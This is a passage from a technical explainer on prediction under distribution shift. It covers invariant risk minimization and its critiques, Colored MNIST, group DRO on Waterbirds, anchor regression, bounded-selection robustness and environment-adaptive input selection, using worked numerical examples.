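To make it practical, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. The obvious penalty is the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, but it behaves badly. If Φ multiplies X₂ by a tiny number, the best classifier multiplies it by a huge one to compensate, so the penalty explodes just before X₂ disappears. They use the slope of the risk with respect to w instead, which is zero when w is the best classifier and changes smoothly. They also fix w at the number 1, because Φ can absorb any other value. Φ(x) is then itself the prediction. The result is called IRMv1:

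minimize Σ_e { R_e(Φ) + λ · [slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1]² } over Φ

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is positive if multiplying all the predictions by some number other than 1 would reduce the loss in environment e. With λ = 0, the method is ERM.

The three-variable example shows what each term does. Suppose the noise in X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. For the prediction aX₁ + bX₂ and squared loss, half the slope is

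[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] · σ² + b²

In a single environment, many combinations of a and b make this expression zero, including the least-squares rule that relies mostly on X₂. It can be zero in both environments only if the bracket and b² are both zero. This requires b = 0, so the penalty eliminates the effect, X₂, and leaves a as either 0 or 1. Minimising the training loss then gives a = 1, because predicting Y by X₁ has errors of 10 and 20, compared with 20 and 40 for always predicting zero. The minimax proof supports the same predictor. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) uses this example to argue that invariance both reveals how the data arise and helps prediction in new environments.

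Invariant causal prediction cannot find X₁ here because the noise in Y varies between the environments, but IRM can. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss in the worst training environment, would also fail to find X₁. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such methods amount to minimizing a weighted average of the environments' losses, and every such average favours X₂.

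Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that IRM can work when the recorded inputs are unknown linear mixtures of causes and effects, which is a crude model of pixels. For d inputs and a representation that keeps r dimensions, about d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments are enough for invariance across them to extend to all environments. With 20 inputs and 10 causal dimensions, that is 12 environments. In simulations of this size with only three environments, IRM still estimated the weights of causes and effects more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction. They were unable to prove a similar result for nonlinear representations.

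### Colored MNIST

Their best-known experiment, Colored MNIST, adds a shortcut to the handwritten digits:

1. Give each image the label 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip the label in 25 percent of cases, so that a digit's shape predicts it with at most 75 percent accuracy.
3. Colour the image red if the label is 1 and green if it is 0, but use the wrong colour in 20 percent of cases in one training environment, 10 percent in the other, and 90 percent in the test environment.

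In the training environments, colour predicts the label more accurately than shape does, with an average accuracy of 85 percent. In the test environment, predicting the label from colour in the same way is right only 10 percent of the time.

| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
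| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mostly on colour, while IRM relied mostly on shape and came within about six points of the model trained without colour.

However, the comparison favoured IRM. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that Arjovsky and colleagues used accuracy in the test environment to choose IRM's settings, but chose ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared loss and random settings for both methods, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the IRM model that did best on the training objective had a notably higher test loss than a model that always predicts zero. The penalty can therefore remove a shortcut, but a developer with no data from the new environment has no principled way to set λ.

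Arjovsky and colleagues themselves expect ERM to do well on many ordinary image tasks. When people label pictures by looking at them, the picture causes the label, and this relation is probably much the same everywhere. They expect invariance to matter more when the label comes from elsewhere, such as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

Risk extrapolation (V-REx), which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces IRM's slope penalty with the variance of the risks across the training environments. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses colour has error rates of 20 and 10 percent, while one that uses shape has 25 percent in both environments, so only the first incurs a penalty. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, note that V-REx and similar methods aim for a stronger kind of invariance than IRM, in which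 the whole distribution of Y given Φ(X) is stable, not just its average. This can be a disadvantage, as in the three-variable example, where X₁ alone has errors of 10 and 20, but the least-squares rule for the first environment, which uses both inputs, has errors of 0.91 and 0.99. V-REx would prefer the least-squares rule because its errors vary less, even though it uses an effect of Y.

### Too few environments

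Rosenfeld and colleagues tested IRM's logic on a simple model with unlimited data. Each case has an outcome of +1 or −1, invariant features whose relation to the outcome never changes, and environmental features whose averages for each outcome depend on the environment. The learner sees a mixture of the two kinds of features.

Suppose pictures of cows and camels have two background features, each with variance 1. For cows, the features average 3 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 3 in the other. For camels, the averages are the negatives of these. Each feature's relation to the animal varies, so IRM should discard both. But their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both environments. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both, and the sum passes IRM's test. A representation that contains the sum and the animal's shape predicts better than shape alone, so IRM's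 objective favors it. If the cow and camel backgrounds are swapped in a new environment, the sum misleads the classifier. A third training environment in which both features average 3 for cows would prevent this, because the sum would average 6 there and no other combination of the two features is stable across all three environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the mixture is linear. If there are more training environments than environmental features, every useful representation that passes the test ignores the environmental features, except in degenerate cases. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some representation passes the test, uses environmental features and has a lower training risk than the truly invariant predictor. IRM's optimum then depends on the background.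 If the background is informative enough, some representations can even use it alone and still have a lower training risk than the invariant predictor. In practice there may be too few environments, because photographs may have thousands of environmental features and a medical dataset may come from three or four hospitals.

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but isn't. It uses only the invariant features near the training environments and all the features, like ERM, everywhere else. Very few training cases fall in the second region, so those cases hardly affect the penalty. With 100 environmental features, each with variance 1, the theorem allows a version that differs from the invariant predictor on at most four training cases in a million.

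In a new environment far from the training environments, almost every case lies outside that region. If there are five training environments and the averages of all 100 features in the new environment are about 4.4 standard deviations from those in each training environment, the predictor matches ERM on more than 99.9 percent of new cases. If the background's relation to the outcome is also strongly reversed, the predictor is wrong about 97 percent of the time or more. IRM was meant for such environments, since ERM often does well enough close to the training data.

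This theorem proves that a bad solution with a very small penalty exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. The result is therefore less worrying when environments share many similar cases.

### What the practical penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem that occurs even with unlimited data and any number of environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each either +1 or −1. In their example, shape disagrees with the outcome in 10 percent of cases in every environment. Colour disagrees with the outcome in 20 percent of cases in one training environment, 25 percent in the other, and 90 percent in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error.

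| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as originally defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRM as originally defined ignores colour, but its practical version, IRMv1, relies on colour even more than ERM does. The IRMv1 penalty only tests whether multiplying all predictions by one factor would reduce the loss. IRMv1 predicts 0.96 if shape and colour both indicate +1, and 0.29 if only shape does. The true average labels are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. The predictor is therefore too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel in the derivative of the loss with respect to that factor, so the penalty is zero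 in both environments.

Adding training environments in which colour disagrees with the label less than 28 percent of the time does not change the solution. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM, but no worse. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer with an architecture that processed shape and colour separately.

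Sampling noise is also a problem, because in a finite sample even a truly stable relation differs slightly between environments, so probably no useful predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which IRM could learn the right predictor and changed the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point. A strict version of the practical method then predicted zero for every case. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, which makes the choice of λ even more important.

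Finally, several predictors may be invariant, and the one with the lowest training loss may not have the smallest worst-case loss. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two inputs each have a stable relation to the outcome, but the loss from using the second depends on how often it takes informative values. IRM picks the second input if it is more informative in the training environments, even though the first has the smaller worst-case loss.

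### Repairs

One reply adds an information bottleneck, which penalizes representations that carry more information than the prediction needs. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues proposed this in 2021 for tasks in which the invariant features fully determine the outcome. In such tasks, adding the background to a representation that already contains the animal's shape leaves the relation to the outcome stable, so IRM can keep the background, but the bottleneck removes it as redundant. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, however, the background adds information about the outcome, so the bottleneck alone does not solve the problem of too few environments. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) cites another result by Ahuja and colleagues: even in a simple linear setting, no method can succeed unless the causal features in the new environment take values that also occur in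 training.

Subspace recovery, which Haoxiang Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the structure of Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model. Among cases with the same outcome, only the environmental features have averages that differ between environments, so the analyst can find the directions in which the averages move and remove them from the data. Like IRM, this requires one more environment than there are environmental features. If every environmental feature varies more in one environment than in another, two environments are enough, because the difference between their covariance matrices reveals all of the environmental directions. The method also assumes that the features are mixed linearly.

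Vuong and colleagues argue that a representation can work in every environment only if it keeps all the information about the causal features, and that methods based on matching or invariance may discard some of that information when there are few training environments. A feature that looks unstable or redundant in three environments may be needed in a fourth. They offer this loss of information as one reason such methods have not consistently beaten ERM in comparisons such as DomainBed. Their alternative aligns the environments within subspaces of the representation to preserve more of the information.

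### How many environments, and how different

The number of environments needed depends on what may vary between them. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two are enough for IRM as originally defined if inputs and outcomes have finitely many values and all probabilities are sufficiently smooth (analytic) functions of the environment. The two-input version of Colored MNIST meets these conditions. The practical version of IRM has a much weaker guarantee, which requires a continuous range of training environments. If the functions are continuous but not analytic, even infinitely many environments may not be enough, because the relation could change just outside the range they cover.

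*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) finds that two environments beyond a base one can determine a whole causal graph if the graph has no cycles and its mechanisms are invertible and stay the same across environments. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies hidden causal factors that the learner observes only as a mixture, with interventions on several unknown factors in each environment. Under its assumptions, about log d environments are enough for d factors. The logarithm is plausible because ten environments can give each of about 1,000 factors its own pattern of changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues' environments lack this structure, since every environmental feature may change in all of them.

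*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, 2025) examines how many environments, drawn at random from a larger family, a learner must see to do reasonably well on the rest. The number depends on a "domain shattering dimension", which works like the VC dimension but counts environments instead of cases. This approach requires new environments to come from the same family, but the learner doesn't have to find causes.

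Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the number of environments matters less than how much they differ. They measure the difference by γ, the largest gap between environments in the average of a spurious feature at given values of the invariant features. In their linear model, if the spurious features have the same relation to the outcome in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant ones. Otherwise, the number of cases needed per environment is proportional to

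k(d − k) / (number of environments · γ²)

where k of the d dimensions are invariant. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data needed, while doubling the number of environments only spreads the same total over more of them. The formula assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction. Guaranteeing this takes at least d − k + 1 environments, which agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold.

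In simulations, the method identified 20 percent of the invariant features when γ was 0.1 and 100 percent when it was 0.6. Computation was another limit, because the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many cases as trying every subset of features. Zhou and colleagues also prove that on some problems no fast method can match an exhaustive search, if a related problem of finding a hidden sparse pattern is as hard as they assume.

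Their results on photographs are harder to interpret. They compared a low-diversity and a high-diversity version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is associated with gender. IRM's accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 82 to 90 percent, but ERM's rose from 76 to 89 percent. The high-diversity version also lacked the association shared by the environments, which made the shortcut weaker for every method, so the comparison does not isolate the value of diversity.

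### Invariant risk minimization on text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRMv1 on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created shortcuts in three ways. First, they inserted words that usually matched the label. Second, they had a hidden common cause influence both the label and the inserted words. Third, they created selection bias by choosing which texts to keep, so that a feature of the text agreed with the label in 70 percent of texts in one training environment and 90 percent in the other. They then reversed each shortcut in the test data.

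IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, by 7 to 58 percentage points. Under selection bias, its accuracy was 72 percent on book reviews (54 for ERM), 84 percent on news (76) and 70 percent on film plots (21). On held-out data from the training environments, IRM was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ERM, because it did not use shortcuts that still worked there. Its advantage tended to grow with the difference between the training environments. When they were identical, the data contained no evidence that the shortcut was unstable, and IRM behaved like ERM.

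Film genre probably causes the words in a plot description, so predicting genre from the description was an anticausal task. Invariant risk minimization could succeed because Grunenwald and colleagues kept each genre's share the same in every environment, which ruled out label shift.

They also used a natural shortcut, the association between gender and profession in online biographies. They selected biographies so that gender matched the profession's stereotype in 99 percent of them in one training environment and 80 percent in the other, then reversed the association in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43 to 79 percent. The gains were larger on average for pairs with similar biographies, such as physician and nurse, because ERM relied more on gender when the rest of the text was less informative.

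The results were less favourable for actors' names in film reviews. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. A language model may already associate these names with certain kinds of film.

| Method | Overall test accuracy | Accuracy lost when the name misleads |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 18.6 points |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 14.6 points |
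| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 4.9 points |

The stronger penalty removed most of the dependence on the names but reduced accuracy on unmodified reviews from 75.9 to 71.6 percent. The last column averages positive and negative reviews, whose opposite effects partly cancel, so some dependence may remain.

In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output. A fully trained network has more ways to satisfy the penalty without becoming invariant, as Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear construction does. Grunenwald and colleagues also built the environments so that the shortcut's strength varied. In 2021, Yana Dranker and colleagues had tested IRM on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when they constructed environments that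 differed in a known bias.

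## The case for worst-case protection and for adapting to each environment

In the three-variable example, a predictor that ignored X₂, the effect of the outcome, had an error of 10 in every environment, while one that also used X₂ had an error of 0.91 in training. Giving up that much accuracy makes sense only if relying on X₂ could cause large errors in a new environment. A developer can give up less by protecting the predictor only against shifts of limited size or kind, or by looking at data from the new environment before deciding how far to rely on X₂.

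### Protection against a limited set of shifts

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) picks the rule with the smallest worst-case risk over a chosen set 𝒬 of possible target distributions:

minimize over f: the maximum of R_Q(f) over all Q in 𝒬

If 𝒬 contains only the source distribution, the solution is the rule with the lowest source risk. If it contains every distribution with the same P(Y|X₁), the solution is to predict from X₁ alone, as the minimax proof showed. Sets between these two give intermediate rules. Suppose the noise variance of X₂, which is 1 in the source, can rise to at most 12. Both earlier rules then have a worst-case error of 10. The rule (6X₁ + 5X₂)/11, which is best when the variance is 12, has a worst-case error of 5.5 and a source error of 3.2.

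Choosing 𝒬 is difficult. Many methods include every distribution within a certain distance of the source, but Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that such a set can contain implausible distributions, which make the model too pessimistic. However, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that a small set around the source misses subpopulation shifts, in which the target contains the same kinds of cases in very different proportions.

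### Group DRO and the Waterbirds dataset

Group DRO handles subpopulation shifts by letting 𝒬 contain every mixture of some predefined groups in the training data. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group. The problem becomes

minimize over f: the largest group risk R_g(f)

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high losses, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model, with each case counting in proportion to its group's weight. Training takes less than 5 percent longer than usual.

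They tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto other backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. Bird type and background define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The table shows test accuracy for a ResNet-50.

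| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard settings, both methods classified every training image correctly, so the loss in the worst training group was almost zero and group DRO had little left to improve. Zhai and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for reweighting. Group DRO still helped somewhat on Waterbirds, but on CelebA's celebrity portraits both methods scored 41.1 percent in the worst group.

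A strong penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, so the model must make some errors. ERM made them in the rare group, where training accuracy fell to 36 percent with the penalty and 7 percent with early stopping. Group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy at 97.5 percent with the penalty and 74 percent with early stopping. Small groups are also easier to overfit, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g cases. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.04 for a group of 3,000. The adjustment raised the penalized model's worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered its average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

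A simpler remedy is to sample all groups equally often. After similar tuning, equal sampling reached 88.0 percent accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 91.4 for group DRO and 63.7 for ERM. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8 percent, below ERM's 66.4, while group DRO reached 77.7. Sampling groups equally doesn't ensure equal losses, because some groups are harder to learn.

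Group DRO needs a group label for every training case, so someone has to suspect the shortcut in advance. It protects against changes in the proportions of the chosen groups but offers no guarantee if the relation between inputs and outcome changes within a group.

### Selection with bounded hidden influence

Nobody can label groups by a factor that nobody recorded. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, instead limit how strongly such factors can affect selection. They assume that for some number Γ ≥ 1,

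1/Γ ≤ P(S=1|x, y) / P(S=1|x) ≤ Γ

The ratio in the middle is the fraction from the selection identity, so P(y|x) differs from its value in the selected data by at most a factor of Γ. Recorded inputs can affect selection to any degree, provided that every kind of case has some chance of being selected. When Γ = 1, selection depends only on recorded inputs.

In the loan example, officers approved 42 percent of future defaulters and 60 percent of applicants overall. The ratio is 0.70, so Γ = 1/0.70 ≈ 1.43 is just large enough. A bank that assumed this value and saw a default rate of 17.5 percent among its borrowers could conclude that the rate for all applicants lies between 12 and 25 percent, a range that just includes the true rate of 25 percent.

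Sahoo and colleagues look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss under this assumption. With Γ = 2, the worst case at each input x counts the third of outcomes with the highest losses twice and the other two thirds half. A network can minimize this worst case by ordinary training on the selected data if the loss ℓ is replaced by

ℓ/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) α(x) + (Γ − 1/Γ) max(ℓ − α(x), 0)

A second network learns α(x), the threshold above which a loss counts as high at x. If the model is flexible enough, the same solution is optimal for any distribution of inputs that the source covers. A restricted model, such as a straight line, also needs importance weights.

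The bound applies at each x separately, whereas standard DRO bounds the influence of inputs and hidden factors together. Suppose the outcome is 4 or −4 when x = 0 and 10 or −10 when x = 1, and the positive value has a probability of two thirds in the selected data. The average outcomes are then 1.3 and 3.3. If selection may have favoured positive outcomes, a cautious analyst would move both predictions towards zero, and with Γ = 1.5 the method predicts zero for both. Standard DRO predicts 1.3 and 1.0, reversing their order, because its worst case gives more weight to x = 1, where errors are larger, and leaves the relation at x = 0 unchanged.

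Sahoo and colleagues also tested the method on mental health surveys. They trained models on an online survey with a response rate of 2 to 10 percent and tested them on a telephone survey with a response rate of 44 percent, which they treated as close to the truth. As Γ rose, the loss on the online survey increased, while the loss on the telephone survey fell at first and then rose. Standard DRO did worse at every value of Γ. The telephone survey lacked the exact mental health score, so the researchers estimated it from a related question. An analyst with only the online survey could not have found the best Γ, because the strength of hidden selection cannot be tested.

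### Anchor regression

Anchor regression derives its set of shifts from differences within the training data. It requires anchors, which are variables that no other variable in the model affects, such as indicators of the hospital or the experimental batch. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, choose the coefficients β that minimize

‖y − Xβ‖² + (γ − 1) ‖P_A(y − Xβ)‖²

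P_A projects the errors onto the anchors, which means that it keeps the part that a linear regression on the anchors can predict. If the anchors are hospital indicators, this part is each hospital's average error. The squared length of the errors is the sum of the squared lengths of this part and the remainder, so the objective equals

‖(I − P_A)(y − Xβ)‖² + γ ‖P_A(y − Xβ)‖²

The method uses only variation within hospitals when γ = 0 and is the same as least squares when γ = 1. As γ grows, the method approaches instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate a causal effect despite hidden confounding. Instrumental variables needs an anchor that affects the outcome only through the inputs, and it chooses β so that the errors are unrelated to the anchor.

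Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with a hidden confounder H:

A = 1 or −1 with equal probability
X := A + H + noise
Y := X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, and the error of a prediction bX is

Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)(noise in X) + (noise in Y)

Only the first term depends on the anchor. The expected objective is therefore

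γ(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1

and its minimum is at b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). Now suppose that in a new environment something shifts X by a fixed amount t, in place of A. The expected squared error is the same expression with t² instead of γ. The objective therefore equals the largest error over all shifts between −√γ and √γ, and minimizing it gives the best worst-case protection against them.

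| γ | Coefficient b | Error, no shift | Error, shift of 1 | Error, shift of 2.24 (√5) | Error, shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Infinite (causal) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the lowest error of the four only for shifts larger than about 3.5, which is 3.5 times the shift in the training data.

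Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general result for linear models with any number of variables. Each γ protects against shifts that move the variables in the same directions as the anchors did in training, up to √γ times as far. It does not protect against shifts in other directions or a change in a coefficient, such as the reversed sign of X₂ in the earlier example.

The guarantee still holds if the anchor affects Y or H directly, but the method then no longer finds the causal coefficient. That coefficient can be a bad choice here. If A acts on H instead of X in the example, and H shifts by t in a new environment, the causal coefficient has an error of 5 + 4t², while anchor regression with γ = 5 gives b = 2.71 and an error of about 4 + 0.08t². The causal coefficient is worse at every t because it is robust only to interventions on X.

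*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) suggests two ways to choose γ. One is to decide how much larger future shifts might be than the observed differences. The other is to leave out each training environment in turn and choose the value with the best worst-case result. Predictions for new cases don't require anchor values.

### Proxies for unobserved causes

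H is an unrecorded parent of Y, and unrecorded parents can make the relation between Y and its recorded parents unstable. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, argue that this is one reason causal predictors often fail to beat ERM. An input that does not cause Y may carry information about the missing parent, but a causal predictor discards that input.

Their example has two causes, C₁ and C₂, and only C₂ is recorded:

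Y := C₁ + C₂ + noise
X := C₁ − C₂ + noise

The causes and noise terms are independent and have variance 1. X doesn't affect Y, but X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise, so the two recorded inputs together measure C₁. The best prediction from C₂ alone is C₂, with an error of 2. The best prediction from both inputs is C₂ + (X + C₂)/2, with an error of 1.5. In the next table, both rules stay fixed while the environment changes.

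| Change | Error with C₂ alone | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in C₂ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in C₁ | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in X | 2 | 2.5 |

The proxy is harmful only when noise is added to X, and only if the added variance exceeds 2. When C₁ shifts, the causal predictor loses the most accuracy. Methods that search for invariance don't help, because if the mean of C₁ varies between the training environments, so does the average of Y given C₂, X, or both. No set of inputs passes the invariance test, so these methods fall back on predicting the overall average.

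### Choosing inputs for each environment

The best set of inputs therefore depends on the shift, and some shifts are visible in the inputs. In the example, the variance of X exceeds that of C₂ by 2 in training. Extra noise in X increases this difference, and X becomes harmful once it exceeds 4. Nobody needs outcomes from the new environment to check this. Zuo and Wang's method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, learns such rules from several training environments:

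1. For each candidate set of inputs, fit one predictor to the pooled training data.
2. Summarize the inputs in each training environment, for example by their means, standard deviations and correlations.
3. Measure the error of every predictor in every training environment.
4. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, that uses the summary to choose a predictor. Its goal is the lowest average error across the environments.
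5. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled inputs and use the predictor that the selector chooses, or a weighted average of several.

The analyst doesn't have to know which inputs are causes. For data with many inputs, a second version replaces the list of sets with a weight between 0 and 1 for each input.

In simulations of the example with shifts in C₁, C₂ and X, the method had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using both inputs and 3.38 for using C₂ alone. The selector can learn when to drop the proxy only if the proxy fails in some of the training environments. With few environments and very noisy outcomes, the selector did worse than always keeping the proxy (2.80 against 2.49).

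Zuo and Wang also compared it with a contextual predictor, which lets every coefficient vary with the summary. The contextual predictor had an error of only 1.81 in the same simulation, but it lost its lead when they added five irrelevant inputs or when the training shifts were much weaker than the test shifts.

On real data, they predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from the weather, treating each day as an environment. They also predicted individual incomes from census records, treating each state as an environment.

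| Method | Error, bicycle rentals | Error, log income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | not run |
| Environment-adaptive selection | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Adapting helped by 4 to 13 percent on the bicycle data and hardly at all on the income data, where the differences were small compared with the variation between groups of states. Cross-validation set γ to 1 on the bicycle data, which made anchor regression the same as least squares. Invariant causal prediction found no invariant set and predicted the average.

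The income data also showed the risk of flexibility. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary with a fixed list of averages and proportions, the contextual predictor's error rose to 1.18, mainly because Alaska was unlike any training state. The predictor's error in Alaska was 24, compared with 0.89 for environment-adaptive selection, which is less flexible because it can only choose among or average existing predictors.

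### Shifts that unlabelled data cannot distinguish

Adding noise of variance 4 to either C₁ or X raises the variance of X from 3 to 7 and leaves its covariance with C₂ at −1. All the variables are normal, so the two environments have the same distribution of inputs. Yet using the proxy reduces the error from 6 to 2.5 when the noise is in C₁ and raises it from 2 to 2.5 when the noise is in X. No method that uses only unlabelled inputs can choose the better predictor in both environments, however much data it has. The same is true of equal shifts in the mean of C₁ and the mean of X. When Zuo and Wang simulated these pairs of environments, their method's error lay between those of the two fixed predictors.

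An analyst who knows that one of the two shifts is impossible can still choose whether to keep the proxy. Otherwise, comparing how much error each mistake adds may be enough to decide. In the example, wrongly dropping the proxy adds 3.5 to the error and wrongly keeping it adds 0.5, so keeping it gives the lower expected error unless noise in X is more than seven times as likely as noise in C₁.

Another response is to combine unlabelled target data with worst-case protection. Kim and colleagues estimate P(Y|X) separately in each source environment and assume that the target's P(Y|X) is some mixture of these estimates. They minimize the worst-case loss over a range of mixtures and small changes to the observed target inputs. On image datasets that included Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, their method beat the other adaptation methods they tried, especially when there were very few target images.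 The guarantee depends on the mixture assumption, which unlabelled data can't confirm.

### Adapting with a few target labels

A few outcomes from the target can resolve the ambiguity. In the example, the average squared error of predicting Y by C₂ is 6 if the extra noise is in C₁ and 2 if it is in X. With 32 labelled cases, the standard errors of these averages are about 1.5 and 0.5, so an analyst who keeps the proxy whenever the average exceeds 3 would be right more than 95 percent of the time. Kostin and colleagues' theory supports this use of labels, since choosing between a few fitted models takes far fewer cases than fitting a new one.

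Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied adaptation on a large scale in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They used American census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, whether they have moved house in the past year, and whether they have public health insurance. For each task they trained models on one state and tested them on another, which gave 7,650 source-target pairs. They compared 22 algorithms in 261,000 configurations, including boosted decision trees and five kinds of DRO.

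Their own method converts each person's record into a short text, which a language model turns into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. A small neural network learns to predict the outcome from the embedding using 20,000 source cases, then trains further on 32 labelled cases from the target. The idea is that the language model's general knowledge may partly make up for variables missing from the dataset.

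Zeng and colleagues compared methods by counting how often each came first, ignoring pairs in which the best two methods were within one percentage point of each other.

| Task | Embeddings, no further training | Embeddings, 32 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | best in 85% of pairs | best in 86% |
| Moving house | best in 78% | best in 86% |
| Public insurance | best in 45% | best in 56% |

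The target labels helped most where P(Y|X) differed most between the states. For public insurance, they raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 1.2 points on average over all state pairs and by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the largest conditional shifts. In those 500 pairs, the adapted network beat boosted trees by 2.2 points. Without adaptation, the embeddings had made a neural network worse on this task.

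These comparisons somewhat favour the adapted models, because every method used 32 target labels to choose its settings but the adapted ones received another 32 for training. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested the embedding network with 64 labels, either using all of them to choose settings or using half for further training. Further training was clearly better for the moving and insurance tasks but made little difference for income. Retraining all the network's parameters and adjusting only a small added set gave similar results.

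Even 32 labels may be hard to get. A hospital can wait for a few dozen diagnoses, but a bank has to wait years to see which loans default. If the bank collects repayment records only from applicants it approves, the new labels have the same selection bias as the old ones. In the loan example, the bank would again estimate a default rate near 17.5 percent instead of 25 percent.

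## Which kinds of shift occur in practice

Reweighting and training one flexible model both assume that P(Y|X) is the same in the source and the target. Predicting from causes tolerates some changes in P(Y|X), such as those that come from the outcome's effects, but it assumes that the outcome's mechanism is stable and that the dataset records all the outcome's causes. Researchers can't check these assumptions with unlabelled target data, because they concern outcomes. The choice of method therefore depends partly on what researchers have found when they collected outcomes from new environments.

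### Splitting a drop in performance

Splitting a model's extra loss into a part from a different mix of inputs and a part from a changed relation, as in the earlier hospital example, works only for inputs that occur in both environments. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the two relations only on a shared distribution of inputs:

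P_shared(x) ∝ P_S(x) P_T(x) / (P_S(x) + P_T(x))

This is high where an input is common in both environments and zero where either lacks it. With r_S(x) and r_T(x) for the model's expected loss at x in the source and the target, the total change is

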